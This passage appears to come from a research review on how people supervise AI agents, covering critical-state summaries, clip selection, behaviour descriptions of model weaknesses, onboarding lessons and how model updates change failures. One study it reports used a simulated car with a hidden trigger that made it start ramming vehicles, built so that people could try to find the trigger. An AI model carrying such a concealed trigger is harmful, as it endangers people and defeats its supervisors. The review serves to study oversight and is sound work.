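Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, applied a similar idea to supervision by showing people an agent's critical states, where its choice of action matters most. For a car, a critical state occurs when the vehicle in front brakes hard and the car has to brake too, whereas on an empty road it can speed up or slow down a little without consequence.

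Their first definition uses the agent's policy. Many policies give each action a probability instead of always choosing the same one. A state is critical if these probabilities have low entropy, which means that the agent nearly always chooses one of a few actions. Entropy is

−Σ p · log₂ p

where *p* is the probability of each action. With four actions, it ranges from 0 bits, if the agent always picks the same action, to 2 bits, if it picks all four equally often.

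Under the second definition, a state is critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all the actions by more than some threshold. The table compares this with Amir and Amir's measure, using invented values for a car with four possible actions.

| Situation | Brake | Keep speed | Steer left | Steer right | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
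| Empty road | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 10 | −14 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Barrier on the right | 10 | 10 | 10 | −14 | 6 | 24 |

Best minus worst gives the last two situations the same importance, although a car beside a barrier has three good actions and a car behind a braking vehicle has only one. Under best minus average, both situations are critical at a threshold of 5, but only the one behind the braking vehicle is critical at a threshold of 8.

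Entropy gives the same order. Suppose the car chooses each of its four actions 25 percent of the time on the empty road, for an entropy of 2 bits. Beside the barrier, it never steers right and chooses equally among the other three actions, for 1.58 bits. Behind the braking vehicle, it brakes 97 percent of the time and takes each other action 1 percent of the time, for 0.24 bits.

The entropy definition doesn't work with every agent. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always picks the same action in a given state, even when the choice hardly matters, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards an agent for acting randomly when this does little harm. Even then, they found action values more reliable in practice.

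Both definitions rely on what the agent has learned. If a car has never learned that red lights matter, it will assign about the same value to braking and driving on at a red light, and the state won't count as critical. A state where the car predicts a crash whatever it does won't count either, because all its actions have equally bad values, but a supervisor who knows a way out should step in.

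### Three cases for a supervisor

Huang and colleagues base a rule for taking control on the first of these gaps. Before using an agent, the supervisor watches how it acts in the states it estimates to be critical. If the agent does something obviously wrong, or if an obviously important kind of state is missing, the supervisor can refuse to use it. Otherwise, the supervisor starts the agent and compares each new state with those they have already seen.

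| | Critical by the agent's estimates | Not critical by the agent's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor thinks the state is critical | Trust the agent | Take over |
| Supervisor doesn't think so | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |

If the supervisor doesn't think a state is critical, they don't mind what the agent does. If the state is critical to both, the supervisor has already seen and approved the agent's behaviour there. If it is critical only to the supervisor, the agent hasn't learned that its choice there matters, so the supervisor should take over immediately. For example, a car's critical states might include people on crosswalks but not people crossing elsewhere. Its driver should be ready to take control when someone steps into the road where there is no crosswalk.

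The argument assumes that the supervisor is an expert who knows which states are critical. A driver who doesn't notice black ice won't take control from the car. The supervisor also sees only a few examples, so the summary may leave out a situation even though the agent has learned that it matters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that having to generalise from these examples is a heavy burden on supervisors.

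The rule also leaves out how well the supervisor would do and what the takeover costs.

### Needless takeovers in Pong

Huang and colleagues first used Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, to test how people react to critical states. They divided 72 people recruited online into six groups. One group learned only that the agent won 95 percent of its games. Each of the other five saw a different set of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, one lacked an important state, two included states that weren't really critical, and one showed the agent making a wrong move.

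Participants then said whether they would take control in each of six situations. They generally chose to do so only in the two where the ball had nearly reached the agent's paddle, the same two they had earlier called critical. But almost half of those who had seen the correct set chose to take control in such a situation, even though they had watched the agent handle similar ones correctly and, by the three-case argument, should have left it in control.

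Participants may have thought they could play better, or that acting was safer when the stakes were high. Huang and colleagues don't mention any penalty for taking over, so participants may have had little reason not to. But people who had seen the correct set tended to take control less often than those who knew only the agent's win rate.

People reacted most strongly to the wrong move, trusting that agent less and taking control from it more often, even in a situation that was only slightly critical. A missing state didn't lower their trust, and it raised their willingness to take control only slightly, if at all (p = 0.11). With only about 12 people per group, the study could have missed moderate effects. The weak reaction to a missing state is a problem for the three-case argument, because the supervisor is supposed to take over in that kind of state. People were also poor at noticing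 omissions when they checked a model's written reasoning.

### Good and bad drivers in a simulator

The second experiment used two agents that Huang and colleagues had trained to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A had more training and crashed once every 700 time steps on average, compared with once every 640 for policy B. Policy B also failed in a few simple situations that policy A could handle.

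To choose the examples, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps from each policy and kept the most critical tenth. They sorted these into ten clusters of similar states and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Sixty people took part, in three groups of 20. One group saw these critical states, another saw random states, and the third watched a minute of continuous driving. Everyone saw both policies and then rated how likely they were to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

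| What people saw | Took control more from the worse policy? |
|---|---|
| Critical states | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Random states | No significant difference |
| One minute of driving | No significant difference |

People who had seen critical states also tended to report trusting policy A more, but this difference was not statistically significant. Reported trust may therefore be a less sensitive measure than people's choices. In the earlier study, too, robots' confidence ratings affected people's results more clearly than their trust.

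These results show that critical states helped people recognise the worse policy, which is hard when the crash rates differ by less than a tenth. They don't show that people knew where it would fail, because the analysis combined all seven critical situations and policy B was especially weak in only some of them. Someone who trusted policy B less everywhere would have produced the same result.

The group that saw critical states was also less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy. That could mean fewer needless interventions or more failures to intervene when needed. The experiment can't show which, because no participant actually took control and changed what happened.

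### Clips that miss the cause of a failure

A summary made from an agent's training can't show what the agent will do in conditions it never encountered in training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that learns to cross a set of rooms, starting from the top-left one. The agent takes nearly the same route every time, so no selection of clips from its training will show how it behaves if it starts in the top-right room.

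Their solution is to steer the agent into unfamiliar places it could reach, let it continue on its own, and record the result. In an online study, people saw ten clips from random states, critical states or these unfamiliar places. They then had to recognise what the agent would do from a new starting room and predict whether it would succeed. Clips from unfamiliar places led to better scores on one of the two tasks. The method needs a simulator in which the agent can fail safely, and someone has to guess which unfamiliar conditions the agent will meet.

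Clips can also show a failure without showing what triggered it. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students had to work out the trigger. Five watched clips selected by a version of Amir and Amir's program. The other eight could request clips by choosing conditions from menus, such as a start in lane 1 and an end in lane 4.

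Four of the eight who could ask for clips found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who couldn't. Three of those five had considered the right answer and then rejected it. They had no way to look for clips that would test their guesses. They also complained that the program favoured moments close to a crash, which didn't always include the trigger.

Thirteen people are too few to establish which method is better, and the group with the menus was already making worse guesses before using them. But the complaint reveals a weakness in choosing clips by importance. A supervisor has to recognise trouble before it becomes a near-crash, so the seconds leading up to the important moment may be the most useful part of the clip.

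### People generalise from examples in different ways

No summary can show every situation, so viewers have to predict what the system will do in the rest. Suppose two drivers watch a car brake behind a slowing lorry. One might expect the car to brake behind other lorries. The other might infer that the car brakes to avoid collisions and expect it to brake for anything in the road, including a garbage bag.

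In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested whether a summary of an agent's behaviour works better if it suits the way people generalise. They made one kind of summary for viewers who expect the agent to repeat what it did in similar states, and another for viewers who infer the agent's goal and work out how it would pursue that goal. After studying one summary, 147 people predicted the agent's actions in nine new states.

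| Task | Correct with summaries for copying | Correct with summaries for inferring goals | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatments for a disguised disease | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Moving across a grid of coloured squares | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the treatment task, 78 percent of people said they had looked for similar examples, and summaries designed for that method helped them. In the grid task, people used a mixture of methods, and the type of summary made no difference. Those who described inferring a goal were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who described copying. But people chose their own method, so the first group may just have understood the task better.

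Even with the best summary, people got more than half of their predictions wrong. Supervisors can manage with less accuracy because they need to predict trouble, not every action. Still, these scores suggest that a few examples give most people only a rough idea of a policy.

### Three scores for choosing clips

Besides modelling takeovers, Menkes and colleagues proposed three ways to choose clips for supervisors. They search a large collection of recordings for the few that would teach a viewer most about the agent. They can't test every possible summary on people, so they use computer models in place of the viewer. They train one set of models on a candidate summary and check what those models can predict about recordings not used to train them.

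The first two scores estimate the value of the agent's actions. For each score, several neural networks learn from all the recordings, and several others learn only from the summary.

| Score | What it measures on new recordings | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncertainty | How much the summary-trained networks disagree with each other, divided by how much the fully trained ones do | Lower |
| 2. Error in values | The squared gap between the two groups' average estimates | Lower |
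| 3. Likelihood of actions | The average logarithm of the probability that a summary-trained model gives to the agent's real actions | Higher |

Score 1 should favour summaries that include complicated situations, where a viewer would otherwise be most uncertain. But dividing by the fully trained networks' disagreement partly counteracts this, because the same reduction in uncertainty then counts for less in complicated situations than in simple ones.

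Summaries do better on Score 2 when they lead to the right values. For example, if the fully trained networks estimate an action is worth 8 points on average and the summary-trained networks estimate 5, the squared gap is 9.

Score 3 is closest to a viewer who copies from similar examples. In an invented example, a model trained on one summary gives the agent's real actions in four new states probabilities of 90, 90, 90 and 10 percent. A model trained on another summary gives them 60 percent each time. The first model has the higher average probability, 70 percent, but the lower score, −0.65 compared with −0.51, because the score averages the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The logarithm heavily penalises a summary that leaves the model confidently wrong about one kind of state, such as driving in the leftmost lane.

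But Score 3 counts every state equally, even if a mistake there would do no harm. Menkes and colleagues themselves argue that a summary for supervisors shouldn't use its few clips to show an empty road. If most of the recordings show empty roads, Score 3 may still favour clips of them. None of the scores accounts for how well the supervisor drives or the downsides of a takeover.

There are about 8 trillion ways to choose a summary of five recordings from 1,000, so Menkes and colleagues search for the best one with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution. It starts with random summaries and scores them. In each round, it keeps some of the best, mixes recordings from pairs of good ones to make new summaries, and adds some random ones. The scores improved over successive rounds, but the method doesn't guarantee finding the best summary.

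### Collisions and the four-lane car

In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues showed people a summary of one simulated car and asked them to pick out the same car from several that drove differently. If the summary included a crash, people tended to choose a car that crashed, whatever its speed or pattern of lane changes. Some of Amir and Amir's participants also justified their choices by citing single events, such as a ghost catching Pacman.

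A clip of a crash is useful evidence about a car, but it doesn't show how often the car crashes or under what conditions. A supervisor who remembers only the crash may take over needlessly in similar traffic and miss a less obvious fault, such as a car that keeps accelerating in one lane. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should also convey how likely each situation is.

For the main study, Menkes and colleagues used the car that drives well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost. They recruited 160 people and showed each a summary with either a high or a low value of Score 3. Each summary had five episodes because pilot participants had found seven too long. For each of ten questions, participants then watched two driving scenes that paused partway through and chose the one in which they would take control.

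In five of the questions, one scene paused just before the car drove badly. People who had watched the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify driving in the left lane as needing intervention. The other five questions had no clear right answer, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

This is direct evidence that the choice of clips affects where people would take control, but the test was an easy one in several ways:

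- Participants had to choose one scene from each pair, so they could never decide that neither needed a takeover. Someone who would grab the wheel in every lane could score as well as someone who would do so only in the leftmost.
- The car's weakness followed a simple, visible boundary. Real failures may depend on a combination of speed, light and traffic that is much harder to spot in five clips.
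- Everyone watched a summary. The study shows that high-scoring clips worked better than low-scoring ones, but not that they work better than random clips, critical states or no clips at all.
- Only Score 3 was part of the experiment, so nobody knows whether the other two would do better.

Telling people in one sentence that the car drives badly in the leftmost lane might also have worked as well as showing them five clips, but the study had no group that was told this.

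### Explanations that people like but can't use

Other studies of agents trained by reinforcement learning give reasons for caution. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents, each to pursue one of four goals, including losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' behaviour and asked which goal each agent was pursuing.

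| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image with the influential parts highlighted | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Towers and colleagues conclude that only the videos helped people identify the agents' goals more accurately than guessing would. The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. The result for the videos is encouraging for policy summaries, but only 11 of the 100 people identified all four goals correctly after watching them.

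People were often overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation didn't predict their accuracy. When they were given descriptions of the next action, their more confident answers were less accurate.

*ACTER* (2024) found a similar gap between what people liked and what helped them. It tested explanations that show how an agent could have avoided a failure by acting differently. Non-experts rated these explanations better than ones that gave them nothing to act on, but were no better at identifying or correcting the failure when they had them.

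Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) did find a benefit in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. Those who saw images of how the world would have needed to look for the robot to act correctly were better at finding the cause. Such images could help a supervisor who can move an obstacle out of the way, but participants learned about each failure only after it had happened.

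### The missing test with live takeovers

Menkes and colleagues leave more realistic experiments to future work. No published study seems to have shown people a policy summary and then measured their takeovers while an agent was running. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in this field rely too much on asking people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. They recommend measuring results such as the team's score when people work alongside an agent.

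A live test would measure things that a choice between paused scenes can't, such as whether drivers notice that the car is moving into its bad lane. Participants would also have to drive after taking over. When Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded people supervising a simulated robot, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. Even people who had learned from a summary exactly where an agent was weak would sometimes make things worse by taking over.

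## Does telling people where a system is weak improve their overrides?

Developers who know where a system is weak could tell its supervisors in a sentence, such as "this car drives badly in the leftmost lane", instead of showing them clips. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) use the term "behaviour description" for a short statement of how a system performs on one kind of case. Their examples include a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53 percent of the time and a captioning program that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. Unlike an explanation of a single decision, a behaviour description gives no reasons, and people can read it before the system starts.

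Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that are simple enough to remember and that help people decide whether to override and what to do instead. Developers should also limit them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear constantly. Developers can't always just fix the weakness instead, because fixing one fault in a trained model often causes others, and the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find.

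### Reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions on 225 online workers. Each worker judged 30 cases from one of three tasks, which were telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, labelling satellite images, and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and the descriptions. The researchers simulated the AI to control where it failed.

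| Cases | Number | AI correct | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 20 | 95% | All kinds | All kinds | All kinds |
| First weak group | 5 | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Two kinds of wren |
| Second weak group | 5 | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Two kinds of woodpecker |

People in the third condition saw a note beside each case from a weak group, for example that the AI was 20 percent accurate for this type of case.

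People given the AI and descriptions scored about 14 percentage points higher than unaided people on reviews and about 8 points higher on birds. They also beat the AI alone on birds, achieving complementarity, but did worse than the AI alone on reviews. On satellite images, there was no significant difference, probably because unaided people were already right about 90 percent of the time.

These gains include the benefit of having an AI at all. The effect of the descriptions alone is the difference in overall accuracy between people who had them and people who saw only the AI's answers. That difference was not significant for any task, though with about 25 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

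Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions to help people correct the AI in its weak groups. This clearly happened only with the woodpeckers, where people who saw just the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and descriptions prevented the loss. In the main group, people with descriptions tended to rely more on the AI in all three tasks. The researchers think that once people could attribute the AI's mistakes to particular kinds of case, it seemed more reliable everywhere else. If so, telling supervisors where an agent is weak may do more to prevent needless interventions than missed ones. But they report no significant difference from the AI-only group here either, so this explanation needs a larger test.

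A misleading accuracy figure may also explain some of the difference between participants with and without descriptions. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 90 percent accurate, but it was right on only 73 percent of the cases they saw. Participants without descriptions saw far more errors than they expected and may have lost confidence in the AI as a whole, while those with descriptions could see where the extra errors came from.

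Relying more on an AI can raise a person's score even if they have learned nothing about its weaknesses. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 percent of the time, and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The way the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. To show that a description has taught people where an AI fails, researchers need separate results for its strong and weak regions, as Cabrera and colleagues provide.

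### When knowing about a weakness doesn't help

Descriptions of the AI's weak groups did not improve people's accuracy on those reviews. Unaided, people were right on only 56 percent of reviews, so even when they knew the AI was probably wrong, they had little idea of the right answer.

Participants could have done much better by reversing the AI's answers in both weak groups. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20 percent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 percent of the time. Following the AI in the main group and reversing it in the weak groups would give 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87 percent. Participants don't seem to have worked this out, and telling them to reverse the AI's answers in those groups might have helped more than giving them an accuracy figure.

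Most supervisors can't use that trick, because a drone can fly badly in many different ways. Warning an operator that the drone flies badly in wind doesn't help if the operator flies even worse in wind. People labelling satellite images didn't need a warning, because they could already see the AI's mistakes. Descriptions of a system's weaknesses help most with errors that a person could correct but wouldn't notice, as with the woodpeckers.

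General warnings are less useful because they don't tell people which cases to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people saw either a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. All three measures reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI appropriately. Some participants became more confident after bad decisions. A disclaimer probably works like advice to be more vigilant, which reduces missed interventions but increases needless ones.

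### How a program can find and describe weak regions

Cabrera and colleagues chose their AI's weak spots, so they knew the descriptions were true. They also displayed each description next to the relevant case, whereas a supervisor usually has to recognise the case without help. Developers of a real system must first find its weaknesses, then teach people to recognise them.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated most of this process in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In earlier work, members of the team had shown people examples and asked them to describe the regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those people later performed better.

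The new method starts with records of how people perform alone and when they choose to use the AI. A program then turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have similar numbers. A region contains every case close enough to some central point:

‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ

Here *e* is the list of numbers that represents a case and the AI's answer, *c* is the centre of the region, γ is its radius, and *w* sets how much each number in *e* matters.

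The program looks for regions where a single rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors compared with what people already do. Suppose people now get 70 of 100 night-time images right, while the AI gets 85 right. Teaching them to use the AI on those images could gain 15 correct answers. If the AI is poor at another kind of image but people already ignore it there, a lesson would gain nothing. The method therefore finds where people misjudge the AI, which may differ from where the AI fails most. It also excludes regions that are too small, too large or too mixed for one rule.

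Next, a language model reads captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, then writes a description. The program looks for mistakes by finding the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and has the language model revise the description. For one region, the first description mentioned a highway at night but not that it had no cars. After the program found a busy city street that also fitted, the language model added that the road was uncongested.

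Finally, people take a lesson on each region. They try one case, learn whether they and the AI were right, and then see the description, the recommended rule, both accuracy rates and more examples. They later repeat any lesson they got wrong.

### Road images and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested this training, or onboarding, on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, with help from an object-detection program. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model that also gave a one-sentence explanation. For each case in a known region, some people saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

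| Accuracy | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On road images, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also decided faster and used the AI's answer more often, for 26 percent of images instead of 17 percent. People who had both onboarding and recommendations used the AI's answer even more, for 67 percent of images, but scored hardly any higher than the AI alone.

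The written descriptions may have contributed little to the improvement because they were so vague. One region was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", and another as streets and highways with typical traffic and no severe weather. Many road images would fit both. Participants may have learned more from the examples and feedback. A simpler course with examples and feedback but no descriptions reached 80.4 percent, only 2.2 points below the full course, and that gap could easily be due to chance. However, the simpler course was not significantly better than no onboarding. It also used regions from a different program, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

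Onboarding made no difference on exam questions. People given recommendations alone seemed to do worse, scoring 69.8 percent compared with 75.0 percent, and they took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call this effect weakly significant, but the corrected p-value is 0.101, so chance is a plausible explanation.

The group without onboarding already knew a lot about the AI's weaknesses, because everyone who used GPT-3.5 first saw a card of behaviour descriptions. The card gave the AI's accuracy by subject, including 85 percent for management and marketing, 43 percent for machine learning and 42 percent for questions about global facts. The experiment therefore shows that the lessons added nothing beyond the card, and people may still benefit from knowing where an AI is weak.

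The card for road images was less useful. It gave the program's accuracy as 62 percent for images with one to four traffic lights and 86 percent for images with none, but anyone who could tell which kind of image they were looking at would already have the answer. A supervisor has to be able to recognise a weak region without first solving the problem. The card did not make that possible, which may be why the lessons helped more here.

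There was also little to gain on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 scored between 42 and 44 percent in the three weakest subjects on the card, while people averaged about 50 percent overall. If people did about equally well in every subject, ignoring the AI in those three would raise their scores there by around 7 points. There were 14 subjects, so the overall gain would be about 1.5 points. That is smaller than the standard error of each group's average score, so the study could hardly have detected it.

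### Which weaknesses are worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why the exam lessons failed. GPT-3.5's errors might not follow any pattern, the program might have described the patterns badly, or accuracy might have been the wrong thing to measure. To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two numbers:

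coverage = failures in the group / all failures

error ratio = failures in the group / successes in the group

The two delivery robots from earlier illustrate both. Each fails on 100 of 1,000 deliveries, but all of robot A's failures are on gravel, while robot B's are spread evenly.

| Description | Failed | Completed | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A is weak on gravel | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1.00 |
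| Robot A is weak on wet gravel | 50 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Robot A is weak on gravel and grass | 100 | 300 | 100% | 0.33 |
| Robot B is weak on gravel | 20 | 180 | 20% | 0.11 |

The description "wet gravel" misses half of robot A's failures. Adding grass covers every failure, but it also covers 300 deliveries that the robot would have completed, compared with 100 for wet gravel alone. The supervisor completes 80 percent of deliveries by remote control, so taking over is worthwhile if the error ratio is above 0.25. The numbers of failures and successful deliveries that a description covers don't account for the supervisor's ability, so the same description could help one person and harm another.

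Stringham and colleagues count a weakness as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means that the system fails at least a third of the time. This is too strict for many supervisors. In the earlier calculation, stepping in became worthwhile at an 11 percent chance of failure, which is an error ratio of 0.125. The ratio is also undefined when a system never succeeds, because the formula divides by zero. The researchers left a school-maths skill with zero accuracy out of their comparison, although a weakness should be easiest to teach when the system always fails.

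The study found that many failures follow patterns. On 4,900 school-maths problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five weaknesses that met the study's threshold, which together covered 38 percent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11 percent of its errors, so someone who learned it would still have no warning of the other 89 percent.

The second explanation fared better. The researchers tried four automatic methods for describing known weaknesses and had another language model rate how well each description matched the real weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method was to show GPT-4o all the failures and ask what they had in common. Its basic form averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions, while the method from Mozannar and colleagues averaged between 2.4 and 3.1. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something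 important, and lower-scoring ones could be misleading. In one case, the real weakness was multiplying and dividing fractions, but the description emphasised adding and subtracting them.

A method scores higher on these ratings for finding real weaknesses but doesn't score lower for reporting false ones. A supervisor who learns five real weaknesses and five false ones will intervene needlessly because of the false ones. The method in *GH-ESD* (2025) may reduce this problem for systems that detect objects in images, because it proposes possible weaknesses and then tests them statistically.

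### Predicting failures after a lesson

To test the third explanation, Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. Participants didn't have to answer the questions themselves. They then took a lesson that used the descriptions from the earlier study and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 did better after the lesson, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points on average, compared with 11 for the others.

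The results varied greatly by subject.

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Not covered by any description | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People seem to have done worse in the last four subjects because they applied the descriptions too widely. They had learned that GPT-3.5 was good at sociology, and some may have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and three times afterwards. They had also learned that it was weak at maths, and may have assumed the same of statistics and machine learning. The Volvo drivers who trusted their car to avoid obstacles overgeneralised in the same way. Lessons might work better if they included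 cases just outside each region, such as a moral question next to a sociology one.

The improvement is also hard to interpret. Everyone judged the same questions twice, and no comparison group did so without a lesson, so some people may have improved just by thinking again. The sample was small and consisted of doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers recruited them because online workers in a pilot study often misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons.

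The five questions that matched no description are a bigger problem. The right response to them was "uncertain", which people had little reason to choose before they knew what the descriptions covered. If these questions counted as a quarter of the total score, the rise from 0 to 63 percent on them added about 16 points. That would be most or all of the average gain, so people may have improved mainly at recognising when they had no rule to apply.

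Stringham and colleagues are right that someone can recognise when an AI is likely to fail and still be unable to answer the question themselves. Measuring people's predictions of AI failure separately shows whether a lesson taught them to recognise it. A study of overrides also has to measure the final result, to distinguish people who didn't learn from people who couldn't use what they learned.

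### Descriptions go stale when a system changes

A developer may spend months finding a system's weaknesses and then replace the system. Researchers use the term "negative flips" for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several language models grade how well a passage answered a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7 percent of the cases that version 3.1 had graded correctly. Suppose a system improves from 900 correct answers in 1,000 to 930, but gets 5.7 percent of the answers it previously had right wrong. It has lost about 51 correct answers and gained 81. A supervisor who still leaves the system alone on the 51 and steps in on the 81 will miss the new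 errors and intervene needlessly where the system is now correct.

A description may also hold for only one set of instructions to the model. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, agreement with human graders on one set of passages fell from 56 to 36 percent under one set of instructions and rose from 39 to 45 percent under another. A company that changes its instructions may therefore need new descriptions even if it keeps the same model.

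Supervisors could cope more easily if updates only affected cases that were already difficult. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this with small, openly available models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, negative flips were concentrated where the old model had been unsure (AUROC 0.74 to 0.84 for five updates). On a set of programming problems, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, little better than guessing overall. No other signal worked for every task and update. One updated model changed its answer for the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale to the howler monkey, a change that a warning to supervisors would probably not have covered.

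Systems may even change without a new version number. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote database code that passed every test one day and code that failed a security-related test the next. The researchers suspect a hidden change in the service, although a single different result could also be random variation.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis after every update and giving people new descriptions. This seems necessary, but people also have to unlearn the old descriptions, and none of these studies tested how well they do that. Supervisors can run some checks themselves. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some people tried an AI on moves with obvious answers before deciding how much to rely on it. A quick trial like this could reveal a serious fault after an update, but passing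 it is only weak evidence that the system can handle hard cases.

### When errors become rare or scattered

Better systems may have fewer weaknesses to teach people about. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searched automatically for failures in recent language models and found that models with lower error rates also had fewer clusters of failures (a correlation of 0.86). *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) dropped one set of factual questions because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3 percent of them correctly, which left people very little room to improve on it.

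The concentration of the remaining errors is what matters to a supervisor. Suppose an agent fails on 100 of 10,000 tasks, and a description covers half of those failures. As in the earlier calculation, a takeover rescues 80 percent of failing tasks and ruins 10 percent of the others.

| Tasks that fit the description | Agent's failure rate on them | Failures prevented | Failures caused | Net result |
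|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 40 | 15 | 25 fewer failures |
| 1,000 | 5% | 40 | 95 | 55 more failures |

Both descriptions are true and have the same coverage, but a supervisor who took over whenever the second one applied would make things worse. If the failures were spread evenly over all 10,000 tasks, no description could justify a takeover.

Some recent models make mostly one type of error, while others make several. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested language models on Cangjie, a little-used programming language, and found that the most common failure was using the syntax of other languages. This accounted for almost all of the weaker models' failures, while GPT-5 made a wider range of mistakes. A programmer could easily remember to check for foreign syntax. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) tested an insurance model on 1,500 cases and found that no single type of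 error dominated. The model's few real mistakes included missing repairs, wrong repairs and wrong parts.

A description may help supervisors decide where to look even if it can't justify a takeover. The earlier rule for how often to check an agent implies checking five times as often where failures are 25 times as common. The second description in the table could therefore help a supervisor who examined the tasks it covers more closely and took over only when something looked wrong.

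Rare weaknesses also take longer to find. If 2 percent of an agent's tasks fall in a weak region and the agent fails on a quarter of those, developers need about 4,000 test cases to expect 20 failures from that region. They may have to repeat the testing after every update.

The teaching experiments don't show how well people learn the weaknesses of current systems, because they used a simulated AI, an older object detector or GPT-3.5. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well an AI's errors match people's expectations and how clearly people can see the pattern in those errors. For example, a calculator is nothing like a person, but people use it easily because they know what it can do. They call for experiments that vary how easily people can learn an AI's errors, which would show whether people find it easier to supervise a system whose weakness is strange but consistent than one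 whose weakness is familiar but has no clear boundary.

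## How do people oversee AI agents that carry out long tasks?

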